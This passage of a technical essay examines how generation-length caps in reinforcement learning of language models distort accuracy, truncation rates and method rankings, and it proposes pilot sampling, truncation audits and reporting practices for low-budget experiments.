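| 8,192 | 81.8 | 24.8 | 70.9 | 43.9 | 55.3 | 2,915 |
| 6,144 | 80.9 | 20.2 | 66.2 | 42.1 | 52.3 | 2,009 |
| 4,096 | 77.7 | 19.2 | 62.2 | 38.5 | 49.4 | 1,646 |

With a cap of 8,192 tokens, responses became 71% shorter and average accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. Accuracy on AIME fell more, by 4.1 points, although that is little more than one of the benchmark's 30 problems. At 4,096 tokens, the model had lost a third of its AIME accuracy but only 7% of its accuracy on the easier MATH-500.

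Liu, Zhou and colleagues attribute the uneven losses across benchmarks to the length that hard problems require. More than 75% of responses to AIME problems exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% for MATH-500. In training, the cap cut off over 45% of responses at first and still over 10% after 200 steps. AMC fits this explanation less neatly, because it lost 9.4 points at the lowest cap, almost as many as AIME. But its score fell only at caps below 8,192 tokens, as one would expect if its problems need responses of moderate length.

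A cap of about 8K therefore reduced this model's AIME accuracy somewhat, while the 7-billion-parameter models of He and colleagues and the AceReason project ended their 8K stages about as accurate as they started. Model size may matter, since a smaller model may need more attempts to reach the same answer. Training length may matter too. If the 1.5B run lasted only a few hundred steps, it could have ended during a dip like the one in the AceReason run.

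Responses can be made shorter without the loss. Liu, Zhou and colleagues also trained with a limit of 16,384 tokens, which responses rarely reached, and gave correct answers a bonus of 0.5 if they stayed under a shorter target length. A long correct answer still earned the full reward for being correct, whereas under the low cap it would have counted as a mistake. A version that adjusted the target to each problem's difficulty raised AIME accuracy by 6.1 points and used 63% fewer tokens than the original model.

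That works out at about 35% accuracy with 5,900 tokens per response, compared with 24.8% and 4,465 tokens for the model trained at the 8,192 cap. The extra 1,400 tokens are unlikely to account for all of the 10-point gap. Penalising correct long answers probably caused part of it, although the adjustable targets could have helped in other ways too. The better method needs the higher cap, which is a problem for anyone with limited memory.

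### Slower learning and a higher ceiling

If more room is better in the end, a run that starts with a high cap should win eventually, but it may take a long time. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how long. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths with generation limits of 14K and 32K tokens and fitted this curve to its pass rate on held-out problems:

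pass rate = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the computing time in GPU-hours, R_0 is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the computing time at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

| Generation limit | Ceiling (A) | GPU-hours to half the gain (C_mid) | Steepness (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14K | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
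| 32K | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |

The longer limit raised the ceiling by 3.5 points, but the run took more than four times as long to get halfway to it. Three repeated runs at 14K suggested an error margin of about 2 points on the ceiling, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The fitted values allow a calculation of what a researcher would see with different budgets. The last two columns assume a starting pass rate of 30%, chosen only for illustration:

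| GPU-hours | Share of total gain, 14K | Share of total gain, 32K | Pass rate, 14K | Pass rate, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 70% | 12% | 52% | 34% |
| 16,000 | 97% | 66% | 60% | 53% |
| 50,000 | Nearly 100% | 94% | 61% | 63% |

On these assumptions, the curves cross at about 35,000 GPU-hours. With less computing time than that, the shorter limit would give better results, but this would not show that the model has no use for longer reasoning.

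Low-budget experiments use far fewer GPU-hours than this table covers. Khatri and colleagues excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours from their fits because early training often deviates from the curve, and a single GPU would need two months to get that far. Smaller models learn in fewer GPU-hours, so these figures don't apply to them directly, but raising the cap without extending training still puts the experiment at an earlier point on a slower curve.

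These runs also softened the limit. When the model's reasoning in the 14K runs reached a random point between 10K and 12K tokens, the code inserted a sentence announcing that time was up, and the model then had 2K tokens to write its answer. The truncation rate stayed below 5% for most of the training, but the limit could have affected more responses than that, because a response whose reasoning was interrupted could still end normally and count as finished. A hard cap, which leaves no chance to answer, might have produced a larger gap between 14K and 32K.

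Khatri and colleagues found that in less stable recipes, when 10–15% of responses were truncated, performance typically collapsed and did not recover. The Skywork run by He and colleagues began with about 40% truncated and trained successfully. Whether truncation is rising or falling may matter more than its level, since it fell quickly in the Skywork run but tended to climb in the runs that collapsed. If a low-cap run collapses in this way, its final score reflects the instability and gives little information about how the method would perform with a higher cap.

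Longer responses take more time to generate, which explains part of the slow start, but an earlier experiment by Yeo and colleagues shows that it can't explain everything. They trained their 8-billion-parameter Llama model with context windows of 4K, 8K and 16K tokens, which left caps of 2,048, 6,144 and 14,336 tokens for the response. Every run used the same number of training samples, and the 16K run probably used the most computing time, yet the 8K run performed better than both the 4K and 16K runs.

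Yeo and colleagues suggest that a model may need more training samples to learn to use a larger window. One plausible reason is that each response gets a single reward at the end, so with 14,000 tokens instead of 2,000, it is harder to tell which tokens earned it, and each update is noisier. A longer run at 16K would test this explanation, and Khatri and colleagues' fitted curves suggest that it would eventually overtake the run at 8K.

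### Training short and testing long

Raising the cap takes much less compute in testing than in training, because testing needs no gradients or repeated rounds of sampling. It would therefore be useful if a model trained with a low cap could use a higher one later. Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *e3*, studied when this works. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on fairly easy maths problems with caps of 4K, 8K and 16K tokens and tested the resulting models at up to 32K.

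The model trained with a 4K cap did best when tested at 4K. When the test cap was raised, its accuracy stopped improving at 8K, and it tended to end its responses early with wrong answers. The model trained at 8K kept improving at test caps well above 8K. When tested at 16K, it beat the model trained at 16K, which fits the slow start seen in the other experiments. An experimenter who tested only at 4K would therefore have chosen the training cap that left the model least able to benefit from longer responses.

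A low cap can have this effect because it reverses a training pressure towards longer responses. When the model finishes a response with a wrong answer, the update makes every token in it less likely, including the end token. Some of the lost probability goes to continuing, for example with "Wait" and another check. Setlur and colleagues tested this by removing the updates from wrong answers. On the number puzzle Countdown, response length and the number of attempts levelled off and performance fell. Under a low cap, however, many of the responses that continue reach the limit and are penalised, so the model learns to commit to its first answer.

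Continuing helps only if the model can recognise a right answer when it finds one. Setlur and colleagues describe an idealised model that makes up to k independent attempts, fails each with probability p, and always knows whether it has succeeded:

P(success) = 1 − p^k

Suppose a model can check its answers, and each attempt takes 500 tokens and fails 80% of the time. A cap of 2,000 tokens allows 4 attempts and a 59% success rate, while a cap of 8,000 allows 16 attempts and a 97% success rate. A model that can't check its answers gains nothing from the extra attempts because it has no way to pick out a correct one. It can improve only by making its first attempt better, and a low cap hardly interferes with that.

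Setlur and colleagues' experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model support this account. In Countdown, where checking an equation is much easier than finding one, performance rose steadily as the training cap went from 512 to 2,048 tokens. Models trained with caps of 512 or 1,024 tokens continued to improve when tests allowed 8 to 16 times as many tokens. On multiplication of long numbers, which the model was poor at checking, allowing 16 times as many tokens in tests added at most 2 points. Once they had taught the model to verify its multiplication, it began to benefit from longer responses on that task too.

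With the same model and similar caps, the capped result understated the model's ability on one task but not on the other. The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. When Setlur and colleagues trained with an 8K cap on a mixture of easy, medium and hard problems, responses became shorter. The model trained only on easy problems did best on AIME 2025 when tested with a 32K limit, even though AIME problems resemble the hard ones. The hard problems usually needed more than 8K tokens, so training on them mainly taught the model to stop reasoning early.

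Their remedy is to raise the cap and the difficulty together. For each stage, they choose the smallest cap B that the model can use sensibly and that meets this condition:

accuracy with a limit of 2B ≤ 1.2 × accuracy with a limit of B

If a model scores 30% at 8K and 34% at 16K, 8K is enough for that stage. If it instead scores 40% at 16K, the 8K cap is too low for these problems. The factor of 1.2 is a rule of thumb and applies only to the current stage.

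Setlur and colleagues trained on easy problems with an 8K cap, then on medium and hard ones at 16K. They ruled out 24K because of GPU memory. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 35.5% to 43.8%, and the model improved further between 16K and 32K. On Countdown, they could start with a cap of 256 tokens because the first puzzles used only three or four numbers. Verma's Countdown run had failed completely under the same cap. Whether 256 tokens are enough depends on how much the model writes before training and how hard the puzzles are, so neither result applies to Countdown in general.

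The effect of a low cap also depends on the starting model. A model that already writes long, useful reasoning can lose it under a low cap, as the AIME scores of the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model suggest. If a model starts with short answers, the cap may not affect it until its responses have grown, and from then on the cap limits further gains. Early results from such a run are more likely to hold at a higher cap than the point where its accuracy levels off.

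### When the order of methods changes

Much low-budget research asks which of two methods is better, and their ranking could stay the same when the cap changes, even if every score changes. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful test because it compares GRPO with self-distillation at two training caps. In self-distillation, one copy of the model sees the correct solution, and the copy in training learns to match its token-by-token predictions. The main experiments used a training cap of 20,480 tokens, and a repeat of the comparison used 4,096. The standard test limit was 38,912 tokens.

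| Measure | Training cap of 20,480 | Training cap of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Training score, early | GRPO ahead | Self-distillation ahead |
| Training score, later | GRPO ahead | About equal |
| AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 | GRPO ahead | GRPO ahead |

The cap affected which method had the higher training score, but not which did better on the two benchmarks. Self-distillation makes responses shorter, so more of them fit within 4,096 tokens, and Kim and colleagues think this probably explains its fast start. A researcher who stopped early and reported the training score would have picked self-distillation, although even at 4,096 tokens it did worse on the new problems in the benchmarks.

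The early lead also depends on the size of the dataset. When Kim and colleagues used the 20,480-token cap, self-distillation still scored well quickly with 128 problems or fewer, but it fell behind GRPO in training with 512. Small experiments often combine a low cap with a small dataset, and both would favour self-distillation in the training log.

Kim and colleagues also have evidence about the mechanism. The copy that sees the solution expresses little doubt, so the copy in training learns to drop words such as "wait" and "maybe". When they penalised ten such words during GRPO training, responses became shorter and performance fell, much as under self-distillation. This is better evidence than a correlation between doubt and accuracy. It also suggests that the benchmark order was the same at both caps because the damage came from what self-distillation taught the model, and a low cap did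 not remove it.

A ranking of methods is less likely to hold under a higher cap when the methods differ mainly in how fast they learn. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, most variants of their final recipe had ceilings within 2 points of each other and differed more clearly in efficiency. They also found that methods that looked better with little computing time could end up worse with more. If a higher cap slows all the methods down, they are compared at an earlier point on their learning curves under a fixed budget, and the ranking may change even if their ceilings stay the same.

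Findings about the direction of an effect have held up best. Treating cut-off responses as failures shortened reasoning in models with 1.5, 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, across several datasets and caps. In the staged runs, responses grew again when the cap was raised. But the effect of the shortening on accuracy varied from none to a loss of a third on AIME, depending on the model, the cap and later training.

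### How far this applies to reward models

All of these experiments rewarded correct answers. Few studies appear to have tested the training cap directly in RLHF with a reward model. Singhal and colleagues, Lamparth and colleagues, and Li, Lou and colleagues each used a single training cap for each dataset, so none of their experiments isolates the cap's effect. The reasoning results can suggest what to expect, but some of the pressures act in the opposite direction.

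In tests, the small DeepSeek model's responses were far shorter than its training cap of 8,192 tokens, while the model that Singhal and colleagues trained on general questions wrote responses well over its cap of 156 tokens. Raising the cap might restore useful reasoning in the DeepSeek model but produce more padding in the other.

The effect of raising the cap depends largely on how the code scores cut-off responses. If they get a low fixed score, as in the Reddit summarisation work, the incentive resembles the one in the reasoning experiments, and a higher cap should allow longer responses that training had discouraged. If the code scores the fragment, the reasoning results are a poor guide even to the direction of the effect.

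RLHF also usually includes a drift penalty, whereas He and colleagues, the AceReason developers, and Khatri and colleagues all trained without one. The penalty typically adds up over the tokens of a response, so a long response that departs from the starting model's habits can be penalised more than a short one. This could limit how much responses grow when the cap is raised, so growth in the unpenalised reasoning runs is a weak basis for predicting growth in RLHF.

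The slow start at higher caps is more likely to carry over to RLHF, because RLHF code also tends to give one score to a whole response, and longer responses take longer to generate whatever the reward. A researcher who raises the cap from 256 to 1,024 tokens and keeps GPU-hours fixed may get a lower reward simply because the model has had fewer updates.

A reward model may become less reliable on longer texts, as the Skywork reward model's high scores for long nonsense suggest. If an RLHF result changes when the cap is raised, the model being trained may have learned something different because it could write longer responses, or the reward model may have started to score responses that are too long for it to score reliably. The reasoning experiments can't help to distinguish these explanations, because their rewards depend on whether a maths answer is correct, and length doesn't affect that.

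## How to check a low-budget run for effects of the cap

Most checks for the effects of a cap need no extra training run. Generating text takes much less memory than updating a model, so a single GPU can usually test a model at a far higher length limit than it can use in training. Only the last check needs more training, because it repeats the main comparison at a second training cap.

### Before training: a pilot sample

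An experimenter can choose the cap by sampling the starting model with a generous limit and recording where each response ends and whether its answer is right. Sampling several responses per prompt helps because they can differ widely. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) describes three responses by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to the same number theory problem. One gave the right answer after 1,478 tokens and another gave a wrong answer after 3,032. In the third, the model was still testing possible factors when it reached the cap of 4,096.

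Jiang and colleagues classify responses as right, wrong or unfinished at each possible limit. One pilot sample is enough to do this for every cap below the pilot's own limit, because a lower cap would have stopped the same responses earlier. (This fails if the prompt tells the model its limit.) Here is an invented pilot with a limit of 8,192 tokens:

| Cap | Right | Wrong | Unfinished | Accuracy among finished responses |
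|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 12% | 3% | 85% | 80% |
| 1,024 | 30% | 10% | 60% | 75% |
| 2,048 | 45% | 20% | 35% | 69% |
| 4,096 | 54% | 31% | 15% | 64% |
| 8,192 | 57% | 38% | 5% | 60% |

Accuracy among finished responses falls as the cap rises, although every row describes the same model. Jiang and colleagues point out that a different set of responses finishes under each cap, so this accuracy isn't comparable across caps.

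A cap of 4,096 tokens keeps 54 of the 57 right answers per 100 responses, while a cap of 2,048 loses about a fifth of the 57. The higher cap also leaves some room for responses to grow. If training doubled the length of every response, the 4,096 cap would cut off 35% of them, the same share that the 2,048 cap cuts off now.

RLHF prompts usually have no right answer to record, but the experimenter can use the pilot to test the reward model. The experimenter scores each response twice, once whole and once cut off at the proposed cap. If the cut-off version scores much lower, the reward penalizes running into the cap. If it scores about the same, the model being trained has little incentive to finish within the cap.

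The pilot also helps to decide whether to mask cut-off responses. Unsloth recommends leaving its masking option off, because masking can remove every token from a batch with many cut-off responses and make the drift penalty undefined. If responses are independent, all 8 in a batch hit the cap 27% of the time at a truncation rate of 85%, but about 0.02% of the time at 35%.

### During training: finishing and answering

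Suppose the experiment compares two reward functions, A and B, and memory limits the cap to 2,048 tokens. For each run, the experimenter logs the truncation rate, the mean length and accuracy of finished responses, and the share of all responses that end in repetition.

Hugging Face's TRL logs the first two as completions/clipped_ratio and completions/mean_terminated_length. It also logs several metrics whose names begin with clip_ratio, but these measure how often the algorithm limits the change in a token's probability and are unrelated to the response cap.

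If right answers score 1 and everything else scores 0, the accuracy among finished responses is the mean reward divided by the share of responses that finish. A mean reward of 0.45 with a truncation rate of 35% gives 69%, as in the pilot. Together, the four measures help to distinguish changes that look alike on a reward or length curve:

| Pattern in the log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Reward rises, truncation falls, accuracy among finished responses stays level | The model has mainly learned to finish |
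| Mean length of all responses levels off near the cap, truncation keeps rising | Responses are still getting longer |
| Accuracy among finished responses rises, truncation rises, reward does not | The model finishes mainly when it is likely to be right |
| Truncation and repetition rise together | More responses are stuck in loops, which a higher cap may not fix |

Another useful check is to compare the truncation rate with the share of responses in which the checking program finds no answer. In the evaluation by Chakma and colleagues, which used a cap of 1,024 tokens, the two were nearly equal, at 9.6% and 9.8%.

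If many more responses hit the cap than are recorded as having no answer, the program is accepting answers from unfinished text. In *Retrieved but not ranked*, Rashid and Kellis (2026) found this problem when they used language models to pick the best search result. They asked one model to reason before choosing, and 63.3% of its 2,000 responses were cut off mid-reasoning, but their software still read a choice from those responses. They excluded all of that model's results in this mode.

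### After training: a higher test limit

The next step is to test A, B and the starting model at a limit far above the training cap. The code can resume each cut-off response where it stopped, with the same sampling settings, so finished responses don't need to be regenerated. It should not replace the cut-off responses with fresh attempts, because that would give the model a second chance only at the problems where its first response was cut off.

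Even before this test, the experimenter can work out how much the cap might matter. If the first test counted all cut-off responses as wrong, then:

lowest possible score = measured score

highest possible score = measured score + truncation rate

Suppose A scores 55% with 10% of its responses cut off, and B scores 50% with 30% cut off. With unlimited room, A would score between 55% and 65%, and B between 50% and 80%. B could be 15 points behind A or 25 points ahead, so the ranking is undecided. If cut-off responses have the same chance of being right in both runs, B overtakes A once that chance exceeds 25%:

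50 + 30 × 0.25 = 55 + 10 × 0.25 = 57.5

Now suppose the experimenter lets the cut-off responses continue up to 16,384 tokens. Out of every 100 responses, A gains 4 right answers and still has 2 unfinished responses, while B gains 12 and still has 4 unfinished. The possible scores are now 59–61% for A and 62–66% for B, so B is ahead.

The starting model needs the same test. If its pilot results hold on these problems, it scores 45% at 2,048 tokens, so A appears to have gained 10 points from training. But at 8,192 tokens the starting model scores 57% with 5% of responses unfinished, so it could score anywhere from 57% to 62% if every response finished. Training could therefore have changed A's ability to solve problems by anything from a slight decline to a 4-point gain.

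The same calculation raises doubts about the gain that Creus Castanyer and colleagues reported from training on text versions of video games. The 32K-token cap cut off 22.55% of responses before training and 6.54% after. Without it, the score before training could have been anywhere from 56% to about 79%, and the score after training from about 64% to 70%, compared with the reported 56.0% and 63.5%. The cap could account for the whole gain if just under half of each model's cut-off responses would have been right. The true ranges are narrower, because the checker had already given credit to some cut-off responses.

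These bounds cover only the effect of the cap, not chance, which can matter as much in a small test. Verma mentions an evaluation whose ranking changed when the sample grew from 36 to 500. The upper bound is loose if many cut-off responses are loops that would never produce an answer, and the lower bound can be too high if the checker credits an early answer that the model would later have changed.

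A very high accuracy among finished responses is another reason to raise the limit. Rashid and Kellis tested whether showing a model a closely related problem with its solution would help more than showing it a misleading one. They gave the model 210 maths problems and up to 32,768 tokens for each. It scored 69.5% without help, but 97–100% of finished answers were right, so most of its failures were responses that reached the limit. They found no significant difference between the related and misleading problems, but the finished responses contained very few wrong answers for either to correct.

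### A quick audit for many scores

When an experiment produces dozens of scores, it helps to know which ones to retest first. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, used a simple audit in tests of how models refuse harmful requests, avoid needless refusals, follow instructions and resist pressure from users. For each model and type of test, they calculated:

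audit value = truncation rate × |pass rate of cut-off responses − pass rate of finished responses|

Wang and colleagues flagged audit values of 0.04 or more, which correspond to a shift of at least 4 percentage points. They flagged only 1 of the first 36 combinations of model and test, but 8 of 20 in a second group of five models. After they raised the token limit for two reasoning models, fixed a scoring fault and reran some tests, 3 remained flagged. One reasoning model's truncation rate in the pressure test fell from 95.7% to 8.1%, which cut its audit value from about 0.30 to 0.02. On instructions, the same model still had a truncation rate of 48.5% and an audit value of 0.22.

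The product is the amount by which the score would change if cut-off responses, given more room, passed as often as finished ones. Wang and colleagues describe it as an upper bound on the error, but the error can be larger. Suppose the cap cuts off 30% of responses, and cut-off and finished responses both pass half the time. The product is zero, but if all the cut-off responses would have passed with more room, the score is 15 points too low.

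The audit can also exaggerate the problem. Cut-off responses often come from harder prompts, where the model might have failed anyway. In a test of refusals, long responses are more likely to comply, and letting them continue would not turn them into refusals.

In the invented experiment, the audit gives 0.06 for A and 0.21 for B, so it flags both. It predicts scores of 61% for A and 71% for B if responses could be longer, while the longer test gave 59–61% and 62–66%. The audit correctly identifies B as the more affected run but overestimates how much B would gain, so it is better suited to choosing what to retest than to correcting scores.

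### A second training cap

A higher test limit can't reveal what the models would have learned with more room in training. To find out, the experimenter trains A and B again at a second cap, such as 4,096 tokens, and tests all four models at the same high limit. The quantity of interest is the change in the gap between A and B:

change in gap = (A − B after training at the higher cap) − (A − B after training at the lower cap)

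If each of the four scores has a standard error of 2 points, the change has a standard error of 4 points, so only a large change would be distinguishable from noise. Repeating the runs with different random seeds is better than only adding test problems, because training the same model twice can give different results.

Changing the cap may also change other settings. If the loss divides by the cap, the experimenter should keep the old divisor. If the reward includes a penalty that starts near the cap, the penalty zone will move too, and the experimenter should report this. Comparing the runs at both equal steps and equal GPU-hours is also useful, since training tends to progress more slowly at a higher cap.

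If the budget doesn't allow a run with a higher cap, a run with a lower one can still be informative. If a ranking reverses between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, it probably can't be relied on at 8,192. An unchanged ranking is weaker evidence about higher caps, because both caps may be too low to allow the behaviour that would change it.

### Ways to afford a higher cap

Several changes free enough memory for longer responses, and some barely alter the experiment. The table gives calculated, not measured, savings for updating the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 8 responses of 4,096 tokens. Actual savings depend on the software and which of these changes it already makes by default.

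| Change | Calculated saving | Effect on the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Process 1 response at a time instead of 8 | Output scores: 19.9 GB to 2.5 GB | Almost none if the loss averages over the whole batch |
| Compute output scores for 1,024 tokens at a time | Output scores: 19.9 GB to 0.6 GB | Almost none, but may be slower |
| Gradient checkpointing | Stored layer values: at least 49 GB to about 5 GB | Almost none, but updates take about a third more computation |
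| Remove the drift penalty | 3 GB for the frozen model | Lets the model move further from its starting point |
| Sample 4 responses per prompt instead of 8 | Half the tokens per prompt | Noisier advantages and fewer useful groups |
| Choose a task with short answers | Depends on the task | Answers a different research question |

The simplest change is to process fewer responses at once and add up their gradients before updating the model. The group can still contain 8 responses, so the advantages stay the same. Unsloth's default loss averages over all the tokens in the accumulated batch, so the result doesn't depend on how the code splits it. Another option averages within each small batch, so the split can change the results.

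Computing the output scores in chunks works similarly within a response. The code calculates the scores for 1,024 tokens at a time, keeps what the loss needs and discards the rest. To save memory, it must also recompute or process each chunk's scores when it calculates the gradient, instead of storing them all.

Gradient checkpointing reduces the memory needed for an update, which normally stores many intermediate values in every layer to calculate the gradient. In this model, each layer's feed-forward part produces three vectors of 8,960 numbers per token, and storing these for all layers takes 49 GB in 16-bit precision. With checkpointing, the code stores only the input to each layer, about 2.8 GB in total, and recomputes the rest one layer at a time. This adds one forward pass. Since a backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, the update needs about a third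 more computation.

Removing the drift penalty may be harmless in a maths experiment, but it is a poor trade in a study of verbosity. The penalty can restrain growth in length, so removing it could change response length while the experimenter is trying to measure another influence on it.

Smaller groups also have a drawback, because they are less likely to contain both right and wrong answers. If each response has a 20% chance of being right, a group of 8 contains both 83% of the time, compared with 59% for a group of 4. But unlike the first three changes, smaller groups reduce the amount of text to generate, which matters if time is the main constraint.

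Tasks with short answers can avoid most effects of the cap. Verma's final Countdown model rarely reached its cap of 1,024 tokens, so people with a single GPU can study some questions about reinforcement learning on such tasks with little interference. But results on short puzzles may not hold for problems that need thousands of tokens of reasoning.

### What to report

A paper should state both caps, how the code scored cut-off responses and the truncation rate for every condition at the start and end of training. "Cut-off responses received zero reward" is not enough if the code also masked them, and a paper that used masking should say whether the mask came before or after the group average. For the invented experiment, the essentials fit in a small table:

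| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Training cap | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Cut-off responses in training | Reward 0, no mask | Reward 0, no mask |
| Truncation rate at start of training | 35% | 35% |
| Truncation rate at end of training | 9% | 28% |
| Score at 2,048 tokens (truncation rate) | 55% (10%) | 50% (30%) |
| Score at 16,384 tokens (truncation rate) | 59% (2%) | 62% (4%) |

Yang and colleagues come close to this standard in their small-scale maths experiments. They report a training cap of 3,072 tokens and an evaluation cap of 8,192, and explain that the verifier can't reliably reward a response that stops before its answer. They also plot the truncation rate during training, which started at about 10% and soon fell to a low level. They acknowledge that a higher cap might help models that rely on longer reasoning.

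However, they discuss the truncation rate only in general terms, although they compare several training methods, some of which produced longer responses than others late in training. Reporting each method's truncation rate, both in training and at the 8,192-token test limit, would let readers judge whether the cap affected the ranking.
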